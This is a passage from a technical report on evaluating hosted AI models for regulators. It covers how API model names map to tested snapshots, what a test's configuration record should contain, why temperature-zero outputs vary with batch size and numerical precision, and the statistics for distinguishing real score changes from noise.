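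Anthropic may also be an exception to the first zero, depending on how strictly one reads the scorecard's question, which is whether public information connects the model in the API to a published evaluation. Claude Opus 4.7 appears to pass, because it has a fixed name in the API and a system card about the released snapshot of that name. Abraham and Bucknall score it zero because outsiders cannot confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in service match those in the evaluation. The looser reading is enough only if a regulator trusts the provider's statements. Otherwise the count is zero, and independent testing may not be straightforward either, because six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

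### The GPT-5 system card and Replicate's hashes

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample. OpenAI's forty-page system card gives safety scores by category for several variants, mainly gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. But API customers request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor who queries the API cannot tell whether they are testing the same one.

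An auditor could reasonably guess which version was tested, because the date in the snapshot's name is the day GPT-5 launched. But developers do much of their safety testing before launch, and a matching date does not rule out late changes to the weights. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer can have a legitimate reason to be vague, because a precise description of a version can reveal details of its architecture or training. That reason hardly applies here, since the dated name was already public and OpenAI could have printed it next to the scores.

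Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a short string computed from the contents of the files. Changing even one character in the files produces a different hash. Replicate also keeps old versions available under their hashes. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who records the hash can later check that the version in service is identical, bit for bit, to the one tested, and no other company in the sample offers an equivalent. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash. But a hash identifies a version much more precisely than a family name does, and Replicate's system shows that a commercial host can provide one in practice.

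### Settings that the name leaves out

Even a hash of the weights would describe only part of the system under test. Anthropic says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while a model's name and weights stay the same. If a stable model starts to behave differently, the company considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause. Its promise not to update a model's "configuration" therefore does not cover everything that shapes the output.

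The model name also doesn't specify numerical precision. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same model at an undisclosed precision. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to disclose its precision. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits, although MXFP4 also stores scaling factors that widen the range. If Together AI and Groq got different scores on the 200-task test, nobody outside Groq could tell whether precision was the reason.

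Default settings can distort a comparison between models even when the tester runs the same script on each. According to OpenAI, reasoning effort defaults to "medium" on GPT-5 but "none" on GPT-5.1. On GPT-5.6 Sol the default is "medium" again. A script that never sets the effort would therefore compare two models that reason before answering with one that doesn't, and GPT-5.1 could look worse than GPT-5 for that reason alone.

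OpenAI has also moved some information from the model name to the settings. GPT-5 Pro, a version that works longer on hard problems, had its own dated snapshot. OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommends replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol with the reasoning mode set to "pro". Two evaluators can now report results under the same model name even though only one of them used pro mode.

Tools add more to the record. OpenAI lists ten for GPT-6 Astra, including web search, a code interpreter and computer control. Search results can change from day to day, which may make a later run differ, so a tester who allows web search should save the pages the model retrieved.

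The tester's own account is the easiest setting to overlook. In 2026 OpenAI introduced cybersecurity access programmes, under which customers who send the same request to the same model can be treated differently. The programmes are Standard, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and both Daybreak programmes require authorisation. A developer can choose a programme in the request. Otherwise, OpenAI chooses one based on the model's cyber tier and the permissions of the organisation and project. A Blue-tier model then uses Daybreak Blue for authorised customers and Standard for others, unless the model requires Daybreak access, in which case unauthorised customers get an error.

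Suppose two laboratories run the same hacking test on a Blue-tier model that does not require Daybreak access. Both leave out the field that specifies the programme, but only the first has authorisation. The first gets Daybreak Blue and the second gets Standard, although both logs show the same model name and identical requests. The only direct trace of the fallback is an empty value in the second laboratory's responses, and software that discards empty fields to save space would delete it. The laboratories should state the programme in every request and save the complete response.

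OpenAI's fallback changes the access programme but not the model name, unlike the fallback for Claude Fable 5. A complete record needs separate fields for the model name and the access programme.

The route to the servers can vary too. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, Amazon's and Google's clouds have offered Claude through global endpoints, which send each request wherever there is capacity, and regional ones, which keep the data within a chosen region. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, as it stood in October 2025, says that snapshots with the same date are identical on every platform. But the misrouting of August 2025 affected platforms very differently, so a tester should record the platform and the type of endpoint. Some services also report how they processed a request. OpenAI, for instance, returns the service tier it used, which may differ from the one the developer asked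 for.

### When a tested snapshot is withdrawn

A record lets someone else repeat a test only while the snapshot remains available. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, such as chat versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December, sixteen months after the date in its name. Google's gemini-1.5-flash-002 was available for one year, from 24 September 2024 to 24 September 2025, according to Google Cloud.

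After the shutdown, outsiders can no longer repeat old tests on the snapshot, run new ones, or compare it with its successor under identical conditions. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions of GPT-4 only because OpenAI was offering both. If a regulator starts investigating an incident a year later, the model involved may no longer be available to test.

OpenAI makes an exception to its notice periods for safety and compliance concerns, when it promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible. If a company withdraws a model for safety reasons, a regulator would particularly want to check that model's test results, but may have the least time to do so.

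Evaluators should prefer that a retired model's name stop working, because the retirement is then easier to notice. Under OpenAI's policy, a retired model is no longer accessible, so a script that still calls it should fail. Abraham and Bucknall report that Groq automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer variants. Google planned to do the same for two Gemini 2.5 models. After such a redirect, a monitoring script would keep producing scores, but for a different model.

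Public retirement lists can also contain mistakes. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's list gives both 26 March and 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer had pointed out the same contradiction and reported that the model was already gone. Sending a request is the surest way to find out whether a snapshot still works.

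Another host may keep a model available for longer than its developer does. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed it until 10 September, 143 days longer. Abraham and Bucknall report that Cohere's command-r-03-2024 also had about eleven extra months there. A tester could use this time for a final comparison, but only with caution, because the host's filters and serving software may differ from the developer's.

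The materials for a test can disappear along with the model. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers built and ran their own tests, to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to shut down on 30 November. Reusable prompts, which developers stored with OpenAI and called by reference, are due to shut down on the same date. A configuration record that contains only a reference to such a prompt would then be useless. The tester needs to keep the prompt's full text, along with the tasks, answers and scoring code, outside the provider's systems.

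Some companies have reduced the risk that a model is permanently lost. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Neither arrangement gives a regulator a right to run tests. Rebuilding the deployed system would also require the old classifiers, system prompt and serving software as well as the weights. A regulator that expects to retest a model should agree with the provider on access, and on how long the provider will keep all of these parts, before relying on the first result.

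### A record for the 200-task test

The table below is an invented configuration record for the hypothetical test of model X, in the version with classifiers and a fallback model. An outsider is anyone without access to the provider's internal systems, including a regulator who receives the tester's complete logs.

| Field | Entry | What an outsider can check | What rests on the provider's word |
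|---|---|---|---|
| Model name sent | model-x-1 | The requests | That the name always leads to the same weights |
| Model name returned | model-x-1 for 170 tasks, model-w-2 for 30 | The responses | That these models produced the answers |
| Weights and precision | Released snapshot; precision not disclosed | Nothing | The whole entry |
| Platform and endpoint | Developer's own API, European endpoint | The address used | Which servers handled the requests |
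| Date and time | 12 October 2026, 09:10 to 11:45 UTC | Time stamps in the logs | Nothing |
| Fingerprints for model X | First value 131 times, second value 39 times | The responses | What each value stands for |
| System prompt | Tester's text, saved in full; provider reports no additions | The tester's text | That the provider added nothing |
| Safety classifiers | On, version of 1 October; 30 requests blocked | The 30 blocks | The version, and that other customers get the same one |
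| Fallback | On, to model-w-2 | The request setting and the names returned | That no other switch took place |
| Account access | Ordinary account, standard programme | The account and the response field | Which safeguards the programme applies |
| Reasoning effort | High, set in every request | The requests and, roughly, the token counts | That the servers applied the setting |
| Temperature and length limit | 1.0; 32,000 tokens | The requests | That the servers applied the temperature |
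| Tools | None | The requests | That the provider added none |
| Service tier | Default requested and returned | The requests and responses | How the tiers differ |
| Tasks and scoring | Version 1.2, 200 tasks, one attempt each | The task files and scoring code | Nothing |
| Result | 96 passes (48%): 86 by model X, 10 by model W | The saved answers | Nothing beyond the entries above |
| Retirement | No date announced; six months' notice | The provider's public policy | That the provider will keep to it |

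A regulator who had only the first row and the result would credit model X with ten passes that came from model W. Recording the second row as well prevents this mistake and only requires saving the responses. The third row is the biggest gap, because the tester can't determine which weights were running, even with careful logging.

The 55% score, from the run without classifiers, needs a separate record. Users with ordinary accounts cannot switch the classifiers off, so the provider has to set up that version specially. The tester can confirm that no request came back blocked, but not that the weights match the public version's. A regulator can ask the provider to complete and sign the last column for both records. The signature makes the provider answerable for false entries, although it does not make the entries checkable.

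## Why identical requests give different outputs

Two test runs with identical configuration records can produce different answers, even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw of tokens. The cause is rounding, combined with the way servers process many customers' requests together.

### The order of addition

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The result depends on which two numbers it adds first:

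(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101

Three digits is close to the precision of real models. Many run in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds between two and three decimal digits. FP16 holds slightly more than three, and the 32-bit format FP32 holds about seven. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, whose sum depends on the order of addition in BF16 but not in FP32. Longer sums have more possible results. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct answer of zero.

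### Random threads or changing batches

Many accounts say that GPUs, the chips that run most language models, change the order of additions at random. A GPU has many cores working in parallel. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, using an operation called an atomic add, the order of additions depends on the order in which the cores finish.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model's forward pass, the computation that turns the input text into probabilities for the next token, uses no atomic adds, although they do make some other programs unpredictable. Programmers can avoid them with little loss of speed by having one core compute a whole sum, or by combining the cores' partial sums in a fixed order. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues,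 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, also reports that the forward pass uses no atomic adds. Yuan and colleagues repeat the thread-order explanation, but their measurements do not depend on it.

The order of addition changes because kernels, the GPU programs for individual operations, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. A server processes whatever requests are waiting as one batch, so the batch size depends on the load. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The test exaggerates the effect by using large numbers that mostly cancel out. Repeating the multiplication at either batch size gives the same result every time.

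A server that processes the same batches will return exactly the same probabilities. But customers cannot see or control the other requests in a batch, so the variation looks random to them. Switching to CPUs or Google's TPUs does not solve this problem.

### Where batch size enters the calculation

Three operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers. One is normalization, which rescales the numbers that represent a token using the average of their squares. In a large batch, each core can compute the whole sum for a token. When a batch is small and has fewer tokens than cores, a fast kernel splits each token's numbers among several cores and then adds their partial sums.

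In matrix multiplication, every number in the output is a sum of products. A kernel divides the output into tiles and assigns each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of the standard size, too few to use every core of a large GPU, so the kernel may also split each sum across cores. For very small batches, it may switch to a hardware instruction that adds the numbers in a different order.

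Attention, the operation that draws on earlier tokens in the text, computes a sum that has more terms as the text gets longer. To divide this work among four cores, a kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250. It might use a different number of groups when the server is busier.

Attention also depends on how the server divides a single request. Servers cache intermediate results for earlier text to avoid recomputing them. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. If all 128 are new, it needs four. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different numbers depending on whether its beginning is still cached.

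Batch invariance means that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. This requires a kernel to add a request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. For attention, Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the token groups instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always split into groups of 256, 256, 256 and 232.

### Eighty texts from one prompt

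To measure the effect on text, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

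Changing the kernels removed the variation completely, which is strong evidence for the mechanism. The experiment provides little evidence about test scores, because it used one prompt and both birthplaces in the outputs are correct.

### Scores across twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores change for four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and two were ordinary chat models. The benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

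They ran all 12 combinations of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32), always at temperature zero. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these configurations, in percentage points. Each cell lists the values for BF16, FP16 and FP32, in that order.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) |
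|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 |
| MATH500 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench Easy | 1.67 / 1.28 / 0.37 | 2.31 / 1.92 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.48 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.25 |
| LiveCodeBench Medium | 2.28 / 2.21 / 0.44 | 2.08 / 1.84 / 0.78 | 1.44 / 0.24 / 0 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.44 |
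| LiveCodeBench Hard | 1.19 / 1.98 / 0.42 | 2.15 / 1.90 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0 / 0 | 0.65 / 0 / 0 |

For every model and benchmark, FP32 is at least as stable as the other formats, and its standard deviation never exceeds 0.78 points. FP16 is usually more stable than BF16.

The largest figure, which the paper's summary describes as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. It comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If a fair coin toss decided each problem, the score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points, the maximum possible when chance decides every problem separately. A single temperature-zero run of this model on AIME'24 was about that unreliable. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

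Answer length varied even more. For the same reasoning model on AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of answer length for a typical problem was about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Yuan and colleagues recommend using FP32 when reporting a single run at temperature zero, and otherwise sampling several times and publishing error bars. Because FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, they also built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between configurations. FP32 makes rounding errors much smaller, but the order of addition can still change. Batch-invariant kernels instead fix that order, without reducing the rounding errors.

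The results apply only partly to hosted models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which appeared at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, tested models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. It changed hardware and batch size together, whereas a hosted endpoint might run on uniform hardware. API customers also cannot choose the numerical precision.

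### Near ties between tokens

A rounding error changes the text at temperature zero only if it changes which token is the most probable. Yuan and colleagues show a case where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities varied between runs. They ran four open-weight models on four kinds of chip, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei, 50 times per configuration, with other randomly chosen questions processed alongside. Most of the variation was in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and it was negligible near 0 and 1.

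The softmax function explains this pattern. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. If a token has probability p, a small change δ in its logit changes the probability by about

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) δ

For δ = 0.02, a probability of 50% rises to 50.5%, while one of 99% rises only to 99.02%. A model that is nearly certain of each next token is therefore much less sensitive to rounding. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could estimate an answer's sensitivity from the token probabilities in a single run.

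They also expect a considerable effect on text when tokens are drawn at random. This matters when trying to reproduce one particular answer, but much less when averaging over many answers, because a probability that varies between 49.5% and 50.5% gives almost the same average as a steady 50%.

The two studies disagree about how batch size affects variation. Fu and colleagues saw more variation as batch size rose from 2 to 16, while Yuan and colleagues saw less as it rose from 8 to 32. Their designs could explain the difference, since the first study used a single GPU and the second compared different hardware at each batch size.

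### Long answers

Every additional token is another chance for a near tie to go the other way. If each token has a probability q of flipping, the probability that an answer of n tokens contains at least one flip is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q = 0.01%, the chance of at least one flip is about 1% over 100 tokens, 10% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. Over 32,768 tokens, the limit that Yuan and colleagues set for reasoning models, it is 96%. These figures assume a constant rate, which is a simplification because real flips cluster where the top tokens are nearly tied. A rate of 0.01% may also be far too low when the hardware varies. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to nearly all MATH500 problems diverged among the 12 configurations, on average after only about 65 tokens. In FP32, answers diverged on 2.2% of problems according to the main text and 5.8% according to an appendix.

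After a flip, the model continues from text that includes the new token, so the answers seldom match again. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling six requests a second. Most answers matched for hundreds of tokens, and some for all 512. In most of the answers that differed, almost no tokens matched between the first difference and the next.

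Different text often leads to the same final answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K at three levels of server load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the numbers were 484 and 16. Many of the answer changes cancelled out, and neither model's accuracy moved by more than 0.3 percentage points.

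These models solve about 94% of GSM8K, so most lines of reasoning reach the right answer. On a hard test such as AIME'24, a changed line of reasoning is more likely to change the result. If load changed 2.5% of answers on the invented 200-task test, as it did for Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, five tasks would be affected, which could decide whether a model close to the 100-pass threshold meets it.

### Experts, number formats and hardware

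Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts of the network. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding error can send the token to a different one, whose different weights can change the result by much more than the original error. Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert processes from each batch, so whether it processes a given token can depend on the other requests in the batch. Xin and colleagues' guarantee of batch invariance does not cover such designs, because it assumes that each output depends mathematically only on its own request.

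The batch can also affect these models through kernel settings. Serving software looks up the settings for the expert calculations in a table, based on the number of tokens in the batch. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Xin and colleagues found that all 18 tuned settings gave identical bits, so switching between them did not change the results. Engineers can't tell from the source code which settings agree, so they have to run them.

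With some eight-bit number formats, other customers' requests affect the output more directly, because the software scales all the numbers in a batch by a common factor calculated from that batch. One unusually large number in one request can then change how the numbers in every other request are rounded.

Hardware also affects the output. A model that runs on four GPUs adds its partial results differently from one that runs on two. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a calculation can be repeatable on one GPU and software version and still give a different result on another. A provider that spreads requests over several kinds of chip therefore adds variation even if each kind is consistent. Fu and colleagues found about the same amount of variation on each of their four chips, but that does not mean that the chips give the same outputs.

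Techniques that speed up generation can add more variation. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, which changes the size of the calculation. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the engineer monishver11, describes a test that compares this method with ordinary generation. Even with batch-invariant kernels switched on, the test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, though it passed on other hardware.

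### Deterministic modes in 2026

The two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes based on batch-invariant kernels. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* listed only NVIDIA's H-series and B-series GPUs as supported, and the current version adds older NVIDIA GPUs and chips from AMD and Intel. According to *Deterministic Inference*, SGLang's mode is off by default and also works above temperature zero if the user supplies a seed.

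In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether these modes give bit-for-bit identical logits when the server's behaviour changes. They varied the batch, how the server split the prompt, whether it processed tokens together or one by one, and whether it reused cached text. The table shows how many comparisons matched. FA3 and Triton are implementations of attention.

| Software and mode | Llama-3.1-8B, batch changes (of 296) | Llama-3.1-8B, all changes (of 784) | Gemma3-4B, batch changes (of 296) | Gemma3-4B, all changes (of 784) |
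|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 282 | 70 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 296 | 784 | 193 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 296 | 784 | 242 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 156 | 269 | 81 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 784 | 206 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 402 | 256 | 338 |
| Vosti | 296 | 784 | 296 | 784 |

On Llama, three of the four deterministic configurations had no mismatches. On Gemma, all four had mismatches, even when only the batch changed. A regulator told that a test ran in "deterministic mode" should therefore ask whether anyone has checked that mode with the same model, attention software and hardware. A mismatch in the logits can leave every token unchanged, and Qin and colleagues do not claim that every mismatch is a bug. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they support this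 result with a formal proof. However, Vosti runs more slowly than the default modes and SGLang's deterministic mode.

The main drawback of determinism is slower inference. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B by default, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang.

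The slowdown can be much greater for larger models on busy servers. Xin and colleagues tested two models spread over four GPUs and found that the delay per token was 1.6 to 6.3 times the standard delay in SGLang's deterministic mode, and 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM's. The highest ratios came from servers that could not keep up with incoming requests. One customer's deterministic request may also slow down other customers' requests. When Gond and colleagues made one of 11 simultaneous requests deterministic, total output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens a second, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

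Newer methods have less overhead. LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, generates text with the ordinary fast kernels. For requests that need determinism, it then rechecks the text in fixed-size groups and redoes any part that doesn't match. *CoRun* (2026) pads every batch to a fixed shape, and its reported throughput is 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. Detent keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which ones the software picks. Its typical delay per token was 1.01 to 1.22 times the standard delay. These are the developers' own measurements, and Detent's guarantee holds only for one model on one fixed set-up.

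Xin and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between Detent and SGLang's deterministic mode, and both scored about the same as the standard software. A deterministic mode makes a score repeatable without making it more accurate. It resolves each near tie the same way on every run, so a lucky score on a 30-problem test would recur every time. Determinism is more useful for finding faults and for letting an outsider check an answer by running the request again.

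### What hosted APIs promise

Commercial APIs offer much weaker guarantees. For requests with a seed, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to return the same result and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". It also says it may change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year, which changes the system fingerprint. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* is more cautious about the OpenAI models on Azure, warning that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. It adds that requests with a higher limit on answer length are generally less repeatable, as the calculation for long answers would predict.

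OpenAI may be phasing out the seed parameter. A developer reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in the older Chat Completions interface and does not offer it in the newer Responses interface. Anthropic's newer models also do not support temperature zero, so a tester's saved response may be the only copy of an answer.

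## Telling a real change from noise in a score

A tester who sees a hosted model's score fall has to work out whether chance alone could explain the drop.

### The parts of the variance

Three things make a score vary. A test uses a sample of all possible tasks, and another 200 tasks of the same kind would be slightly easier or harder. The model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The provider's servers and the tester's own machines can also raise or lower all of a day's results, as Anthropic's routing bug could have done in August 2025.

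Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers the choice of tasks and the randomness within each task. Let p_i again be the probability that one attempt at task i passes. The between-task variance B is the variance of p_i across tasks, and the within-task variance W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i). For n tasks run K times each, the standard error (SE) of the average score is given by

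SE² = (B + W/K) / n

The standard error is the typical distance between the score and the true rate. In about 95% of tests, the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score.

When every attempt either passes or fails, the between-task variance B and the within-task variance W add up to m(1 − m), where m is the mean pass rate. At a mean of 50%, the sum is 0.25. All of it would be within-task variance if the model had an even chance on every task, and between-task variance if the model always passed half the tasks and always failed the rest.

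Suppose that the invented 200-task test has a mean of 50%, a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10. The standard errors for one run and for five runs are

√((0.15 + 0.10) / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

√((0.15 + 0.10/5) / 200) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

More runs of the same tasks cannot bring the error below 2.7 points, because they do not reduce the variance between tasks. If the tester used the same 1,000 attempts on 1,000 different tasks, the error would be 1.6 points. New tasks therefore reduce the error more than repeats do, although good ones take much longer to produce.

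It takes two runs to see how the 0.25 divides between B and W. On average, W is half the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree. In the example, the runs would disagree on about 40 of the 200 tasks.

When a test runs each task several times, Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each task first, then calculating the error from the spread of the task averages. For five runs of 200 tasks, the correct error is 2.9 points, but mistakenly treating the runs as 1,000 independent results gives 1.6.

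The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text, and found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times as large as the simple one. For MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in many languages, it was 1.88 times as large.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual methods tend to understate uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred tasks. For instance, if a model passes all 30 problems in a test, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model with a true pass rate of 90% would get a perfect score about 4% of the time.

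The formula also omits scoring mistakes and disturbances that affect a whole day's results. Adding tasks on the same day doesn't reduce either.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The right error estimate for a score depends on what the score is meant to describe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical framework by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, as NIST AI 800-3. The agency's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all questions of that kind.

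The formula above gives the error for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the tasks are fixed, so the between-task variance drops out:

SE² = W / (nK)

In the example, this gives 2.2 points for one run and 1.0 for five.

Evaluators commonly divide the standard deviation of the results by √n, whether they are measuring benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. According to NIST, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, though more trials per question would narrow them. For benchmark accuracy, the intervals are too wide. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark without conclusive evidence that they differ on similar questions.

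NIST wants evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating, choose a method that fits it, and disclose their assumptions. It also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's capability. On results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, the mixed models gave scores similar to simple averages, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions about the data, and evaluators can only partly check those assumptions.

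Mixed-effects models also separate the two variances. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Their results on each question were more consistent for "Penguins in a Table", so repeated runs would reduce the error more on "Formal Fallacies".

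### Why a change is easier to show than a level

When a tester runs two versions of a model on the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting intervals for such differences for this reason. If each version gets K runs and has the same within-task variance, the error of the difference is given by

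SE² = (C + 2W/K) / n

where C is the variance, across tasks, of the true change in the pass probability. If nothing has changed, C is zero, and five runs of each version give

√((0.10/5 + 0.10/5) / 200) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would treat a difference of more than 1.96 × 1.4 ≈ 2.8 points as real. The tester would have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of about 2.8 standard errors, or 4 points. With one run of each version, the shift would have to be 8.9 points to give the same chance of detection.

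Miller gives a similar example for two different models on 198 questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But with the correlation he assumes, the variance of the true differences is 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses, so the figures should be 12.9 and 6.8 points.

Measuring a model's absolute accuracy takes more attempts than detecting a change between versions, because differences in task difficulty don't cancel as they do when two versions run the same tasks. With five runs per task, a tester would need about 3,300 tasks (16,500 attempts) to have an 80% chance of showing that a model with a generalized accuracy of 52% is above 50%. Detecting a uniform two-point change between versions would take about 790 tasks (7,900 attempts across both versions).

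The comparison matters most near the regulator's 50% threshold. The table shows what we could learn from five runs before and after a hypothetical update. For the last interval, we assume the update affects some tasks more than others, with C = 0.05.

| | Score | 95% interval for these 200 tasks | 95% interval for all tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 53% | 51.0% to 55.0% | 47.3% to 58.7% |
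| After the update | 48% | 46.0% to 50.0% | 42.3% to 53.7% |
| Change | −5 points | −7.8 to −2.2 | −9.2 to −0.8 |

The model has almost certainly got worse at tasks of this kind. But if the 50% threshold applies to such tasks in general, neither version is clearly above or below it. If it applies only to these 200 tasks, the first version is above it and the second is just below. The regulator needs to specify which tasks the threshold covers and what happens when the interval includes 50%.

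One cautious rule would impose the stricter duties unless the whole interval for generalized accuracy is below the threshold. After one run of 200 tasks, the stricter duties would not apply to a model only if it passed 86 tasks or fewer. Model X passes exactly 86 with its classifiers on, so one more pass would bring it under the stricter duties.

A tester should also compare results task by task, because a large change in a model's behavior can leave its average score the same. This happens if an update makes 20 tasks easier and 20 others harder by the same amount. As an extreme example, a model that always answers "prime" and one that always answers "composite" would both score 50% on a version of the prime-number test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

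### What repeated runs show

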